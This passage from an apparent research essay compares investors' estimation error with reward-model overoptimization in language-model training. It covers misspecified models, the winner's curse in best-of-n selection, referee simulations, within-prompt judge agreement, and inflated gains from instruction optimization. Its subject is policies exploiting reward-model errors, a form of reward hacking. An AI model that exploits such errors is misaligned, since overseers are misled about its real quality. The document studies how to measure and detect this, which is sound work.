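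Investment data can also contain errors that depend on true quality. For example, a database that leaves out bankrupt companies overstates returns most for the kinds of companies that failed most often. Stock returns are also heavy-tailed, but their extremes are real gains and losses. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the rewards of a stock-trading program would remove its incentive to account for them. Capping a reward model's scores is safer when the extremes are mostly errors, but harmful when they identify rare disasters.

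### More data doesn't correct the wrong model

Doubling the data halves an investor's expected loss because sampling noise averages out. But a reward model may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth, and collecting more data doesn't fix that.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example with unlimited, noiseless data. A decision maker chooses a number t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = t₀, then falls in a straight line to 0 at t = 1. The past choices of t are spread evenly, and the decision maker fits a line through the origin. The best-fitting slope is

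E[t · outcome]/E[t²] = ((1 + t₀)/6)/(1/3) = (1 + t₀)/2.

With t₀ = 0.99, the slope is 0.995. The model's mean squared error on past data is 0.0033, so it explains 96% of the variation in outcomes. The optimizer chooses t = 1, where the model predicts 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. A random choice would have averaged 0.5.

We can think of t as the length of an answer and the outcome as its quality, which improves with length until the answer becomes unreadable. The next table shows the results of best-of-n selection in this example. We derived the figures from Bastani and colleagues' set-up.

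| Candidates n | Average predicted quality | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

True quality rises and then falls, as in the overoptimization experiments, even though the data contain no noise. Remedies based on sampling noise don't help, because every resampled dataset gives the same line, every member of an ensemble of such models agrees, and an uncertainty estimate that assumes the model is correct shrinks to zero. Shrinkage based on the actual error variance would multiply predictions by about 0.96 and leave their order unchanged. Limiting n to about 14 would work, but the developer would need to observe true quality to find that limit.

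A model that could represent the truth can have the same problem if regularization biases it. In Bastani and colleagues' second example, a refugee's chance of success depends on a personal trait, not on whether the refugee goes to location A or B. Nearly everyone in the data went to B, so the data hardly show whether the trait helps everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, which favours small coefficients, divides the effect equally between the two explanations. The optimizer then sends people with low values of the trait to A and predicts an improvement that doesn't exist. A second model fitted to separate data divides the effect in nearly the same way, so it appears to confirm the improvement.

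In a realistic version of the simulation, with 43 locations and 33,000 past refugees, no assignment could raise total employment, yet standard methods predicted gains of around 60%. Evaluating the assignments with models trained on resampled data removed none of the false gain for one type of model, part of it for another, and most of it for a third, but the third type did badly in other versions of the simulation. The simulation doesn't show that real refugee-matching programs fail, and the researchers behind one of them responded with estimates that don't rely on a predictive model.

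Investors face misspecification too. The formulas for estimation error assume that expected returns never change, but no one would expect an economy to stay the same over the 257 years in the earlier calculation. Past returns can be a poor guide to future ones, just as a reward model trained on old responses can score new ones wrongly. The comparison fails mainly for the textbook investor, whose only problem is a short sample.

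### True rewards rarely arrive

At the end of each month, an investor learns what every asset returned. DeMiguel and colleagues could therefore test 14 portfolio models on later data without relying on human judgments, and Ledoit and Wolf could calculate from returns alone how strongly to shrink a covariance matrix. A developer has no such record of true rewards. Tang and colleagues note that a reward model's squared error against the true reward usually can't be observed from people's comparisons, so V_e, which determines the right amount of shrinkage, has to come from another source.

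Old data are a poor way to check a new policy, because few of the old choices may match the ones it would make. In the refugee simulation, an unbiased check counted only the people who had happened to go to the location that the new policy would choose for them. If all 43 locations were equally common, that would leave about 23 people out of 1,000. Bastani and colleagues argue that the winner's curse is most dangerous with a medium amount of data, when there is enough to fit a convincing model but too little for an unbiased check to show that it is wrong. Language models are an extreme case, because a newly trained policy may never repeat an old response word for word.

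Monthly returns are a noisy measure of a strategy's expected return. If the difference in return between two strategies has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.1, the average difference takes 400 months, or 33 years, to reach two standard errors. A developer who wants to detect a 55% win rate over the reference policy with the same confidence also needs about 400 independent human comparisons, but might collect them in days. The developer can also choose which responses people compare, while the investor has to wait for new returns.

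These comparisons still measure people's judgments, which may share the biases that caused the reward model's errors, whereas returns are exactly what the investor wants. Rare failures are hard to detect in both settings. A strategy that loses heavily only in a crash can look excellent for a decade, and a policy that causes serious harm once in 10,000 responses would pass a test of 400 responses about 96% of the time.

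## How can one measure how much of a reward gain is error?

The most direct way to measure the error is to repeat the whole process, from collecting comparisons to training the policy, in a setting where the developer knows the true reward. The true gain divided by the estimated gain is the share of the estimated gain that is real. Portfolio researchers have run such tests since 1981, and published experiments on overoptimization include most of what is needed to run them on reward models.

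### The referee simulation

Jobson and Korkie's simulation, in which equal weighting beat unconstrained optimized portfolios, works as follows:

1. Choose expected returns μ and a covariance matrix Σ, usually from real data, and treat them as the truth.
2. Draw an artificial history of T months from a normal distribution with these values.
3. Estimate both inputs from that history alone and optimize, as an investor would.
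4. Score the resulting portfolio with the true values.
5. Repeat for many histories and average the scores.

Michaud, who reran Kritzman's examples this way, calls the true values the referee. They don't have to match the real economy, because the simulation tests a method, not a forecast. If the experimenter also records each portfolio's estimated utility, the overstatement is that estimate minus the portfolio's utility under the true values.

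### The same test for reward models

The following design combines steps from published experiments. No one appears to have run all of it.

1. Choose a referee for each objective, either a strong reward model or a program that checks answers. Its scores count as the true reward.
2. Draw responses from the reference policy and let the referee label pairs of them. Aouad and colleagues drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and split them into 300 pairs per prompt. To imitate an objective that is hard to measure, the experimenter can label fewer pairs or add noise to the labels.
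3. Train reward models on the labels, then repeat with newly drawn labels. Each set of labels plays the part of one artificial history. A remedy that needs error variances has to estimate them from a single set, because a real developer has only one.
4. Put all scores on a common scale. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the reference policy averaged zero, set the variance of the gold scores to one, and rescaled the other models so that their score gaps matched the gold model's preference probabilities. Without this step, doubling a reward model's scores would double its estimated gain.
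5. Train policies with each remedy at several values of β, and score their responses to new prompts with both the reward models and the referee.

Any remedy should have to beat two baselines. The first is equal weighting, because most portfolio methods have failed to beat it consistently. The second is ordinary training with a higher β, because some remedies, such as shrinking every score by the same factor, have exactly the same effect. The experimenter can plot the gain measured by the referee against the KL divergence for each method. A remedy that works only by keeping the policy closer to the reference policy will fall on the same curve as ordinary training with a higher β.

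This comparison requires training every policy with the same algorithm. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different algorithms, because a policy can change in ways that increase the divergence but affect neither reward. They also found that a KL penalty raised the estimated reward at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold reward, so a better curve for the estimated reward alone does not show that the gold reward improved.

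The number of training runs matters more than the number of test prompts, because whatever happens in a policy's training can affect all its responses. Afrin and Shihab trained three pairs of policies to compare two ways of selecting data. The differences in score were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, all in the same direction, but the 95% interval for the average ran from −0.023 to 0.069. Their exact test calculates how often the average would be at least this far from zero if the signs of the differences were random. With three pairs, its two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.25, and it takes at least six pairs to get below 0.05.

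### Three numbers for each objective

The earlier example of helpfulness and harmlessness shows why the experimenter should report the estimated gain, the referee's gain and their ratio separately for each objective. The example's figures come from the small-departure formulas with independent rewards, β = 2 and a KL divergence of 0.31. The second row uses the weights given by shrinkage, in a ratio of 4 to 1.

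| Weights | Helpfulness: estimated, true, ratio | Harmlessness: estimated, true, ratio | Total: estimated, true, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.63, 0.50, 80% | 0.63, 0.13, 20% | 1.25, 0.63, 50% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.86, 0.69, 80% | 0.21, 0.04, 20% | 1.07, 0.73, 68% |

Shrinkage increased both the total true gain and the share of the total estimated gain that was real. But neither reward model became more reliable, and true harmlessness improved by only a third as much as before. Shrinkage would seem to have had no effect if the experimenter reported only the ratio for each objective. When an estimated gain is close to zero, the ratio becomes unstable, and the difference between the estimated and true gains is more useful.

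### Why agreement has to be measured within prompts

If a developer checks a reward model before the full test by correlating its scores with the referee's across many prompts and responses, the result can be badly misleading. Some prompts get good responses from almost any model, and a reward model that scores all of those responses highly will agree with the referee even if it can't identify the best response to a given prompt. But best-of-n selection and reward training depend only on differences between responses to the same prompt.

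*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this problem on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt, and reference labels supplied with the data stood in for true quality. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the highest-scored response to each prompt gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. Landesberg calls this percentage recovery.

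Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. The within-prompt part of the overall correlation is therefore

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06.

A judge with no ability at all to rank responses to the same prompt could still have had an overall correlation of 0.41.

Within prompts, the correlation also has a direct meaning for optimization. Under the normal assumptions used for the best of sixteen responses, recovery equals √(V_r/(V_r + V_e)), which is the within-prompt correlation between score and true reward. It is also the fraction of the possible true gain that training achieves at a fixed KL divergence. Landesberg's results for five judges on 500 prompts fit this derivation well:

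| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The developer needs a slope to find how much of an estimated advantage is real, because a correlation ignores the scale of the scores. In the main benchmark, when the reference labels put a response ten points above its prompt's average, the judge put it 1.8 points above. Together with the correlation of 0.27, this implies that a response the judge put ten points above average was about four points above average by the reference labels. So about 40% of the size of an advantage estimated by the judge was real, if the reference labels were right and the relationship is linear.

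The choice of test responses also affects the result. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery rose to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among similar responses. A developer should therefore test a reward model on responses from the policy that training will change. Landesberg tried this with four responses from a single model and found an overall correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 2%, but the recovery figure is very uncertain because the test used only 24 prompts.

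Ties caused part of the loss. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of comparisons. Asking it to compare two responses directly raised recovery from 21% to 61% on a set of 7,000 pairs. But when two judges compared every pair among four responses instead of scoring each response separately, recovery fell from 26% to 12% for one and from 80% to 69% for the other. Recalibrating scores without changing their order raised the five judges' overall correlations by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged.

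### Scoring the winner on fresh data

A referee isn't always available, but new data can reveal how much of a gain came from luck in the old data. Hu and Tang studied this with language models that rewrite their own instructions. Their formula for the expected overstatement of the best of n candidates, in the notation used here, is

κ_n · V_e/√(V_r + V_e) + (average shared error),

where κ_n is the expected highest of n standard normal draws, V_r is the variance of the candidates' true effects, and V_e is the variance of their separate errors. With n = 16 and both variances equal to 1, the first term is the 1.25 found earlier for the best of sixteen responses. The shared error comes from the score of the current instruction, which every candidate has to beat. It averages zero on new questions but not on questions that earlier rounds have already used.

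Accepting only changes that appear to help adds to the overstatement when most changes are harmful. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by five points and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of five points. The test will wrongly show an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the measured gain averages 2.6 points, which overstates the true effect by 7.6 points.

In preregistered runs, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the questions used for selection than on 600 held-out questions when the program selected on 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a widely used program for improving instructions, starting from instructions that were already good. With 16 questions, the reported gains were 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 3.0 and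 3.7, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9. The larger set made the reported gains far more accurate but didn't clearly improve the final instructions, partly because GEPA could try about ten times as many candidates with the smaller set.

A few fresh questions are enough to remove the bias. The table compares ways of estimating the total gain in 151 runs that used 16 questions for selection. The true gain averaged 6.2 points.

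| Estimate based on | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The questions used for selection | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| The same questions, with shrinkage | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 fresh questions | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 fresh questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 fresh questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions takes 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the program uses for selection. A single estimate is still off by almost as much as the average gain. Shrinkage corrects the average without new data, but under the standard acceptance rule its errors in particular settings ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

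One can also use fresh data to test a correction. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) tested a form of shrinkage on 167 online experiments with replications and found that it reduced the average error of the estimated effects by 21%.

It is less clear whether fresh data improve the choice itself. Hu and Tang tried choosing a candidate on half of the questions and accepting it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, the final accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with the simpler rule, but the difference could be due to chance. Drawing new questions for every round also gave a smaller final gain in the one setting they tried, 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

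To measure how much of a reward gain is error, the developer needs a new source of scores, such as people, a program that checks answers, or another reward model. New prompts alone are not enough, because a reward model that overrates long answers will overrate them on new prompts too.

### What can a held-out reward model reveal?

A reward model held out of training can't reveal errors that it shares with the original. In the running example, only 20% of the estimated gain in harmlessness is real, but an equally noisy held-out model whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the original's would confirm 60% of it. As long as the errors aren't negatively correlated, the confirmed share is an upper limit on the real share, so a low confirmed share is strong evidence of error, but a high one doesn't establish that the gain is real.

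The held-out model may also be no better than the models it checks. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out models with an ensemble on mathematics problems where at least one of eight responses was correct. The held-out models ranked a correct response first on 73% and 66% of these problems, and the ensemble did so on 62%.

The referee simulation avoids this difficulty by treating the referee's scores as the truth, but it may overstate how much of a gain is real. Reward models trained on the referee's labels can't pick up human biases that the referee doesn't have, and another language model may be easier to imitate than people are. A developer who finds that 60% of a gain is real in the simulation should therefore expect a lower share in actual use, and check the final policies with human comparisons.

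### The price of a guarantee

All of these methods estimate an average. A guarantee costs far more, as the limit on overstatement that Afrin and Shihab calculated from two outside measures shows. For each of m prompts, the developer draws two responses, subtracts the first measure from the ensemble's score for each, and takes the difference between the two results. The developer does the same with the second measure and multiplies the two differences. Half of this product averages to the within-prompt error variance. To be safe, the developer then adds an allowance for sampling error,

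C₁C₂ · √(log(1/δ)/(2m)),

where C₁ and C₂ are the largest possible differences and δ is the accepted chance of failure.

For scores between 0 and 1, both C₁ and C₂ are 2. With δ = 2.5% and Afrin and Shihab's 80 pairs, the formula gives the allowance of 0.61 that made their limit uninformative. The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of m, so they would need about 100,000 pairs to bring it down to the typical estimated variance of 0.017.

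Even that many pairs would only make the variance estimate precise. A variance of 0.017 is compatible with an error close to the maximum of 2 in one response out of 240, and a search over 32 responses would find such an error about 13% of the time. By this calculation, data on the variance alone, however plentiful, could not give a useful limit on the error in the best of 32 responses at a 2.5% chance of failure. The developer would also need evidence that very large errors are rarer than one in 240.

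Measuring an average gain takes far fewer reference labels, and a few hundred labelled prompts can show whether most of it is real. When Landesberg used reference labels for only about 500 of the 5,000 prompts, the estimated recovery was 23%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 29%. With all the labels, it was 21%, with an interval from 19% to 23%.
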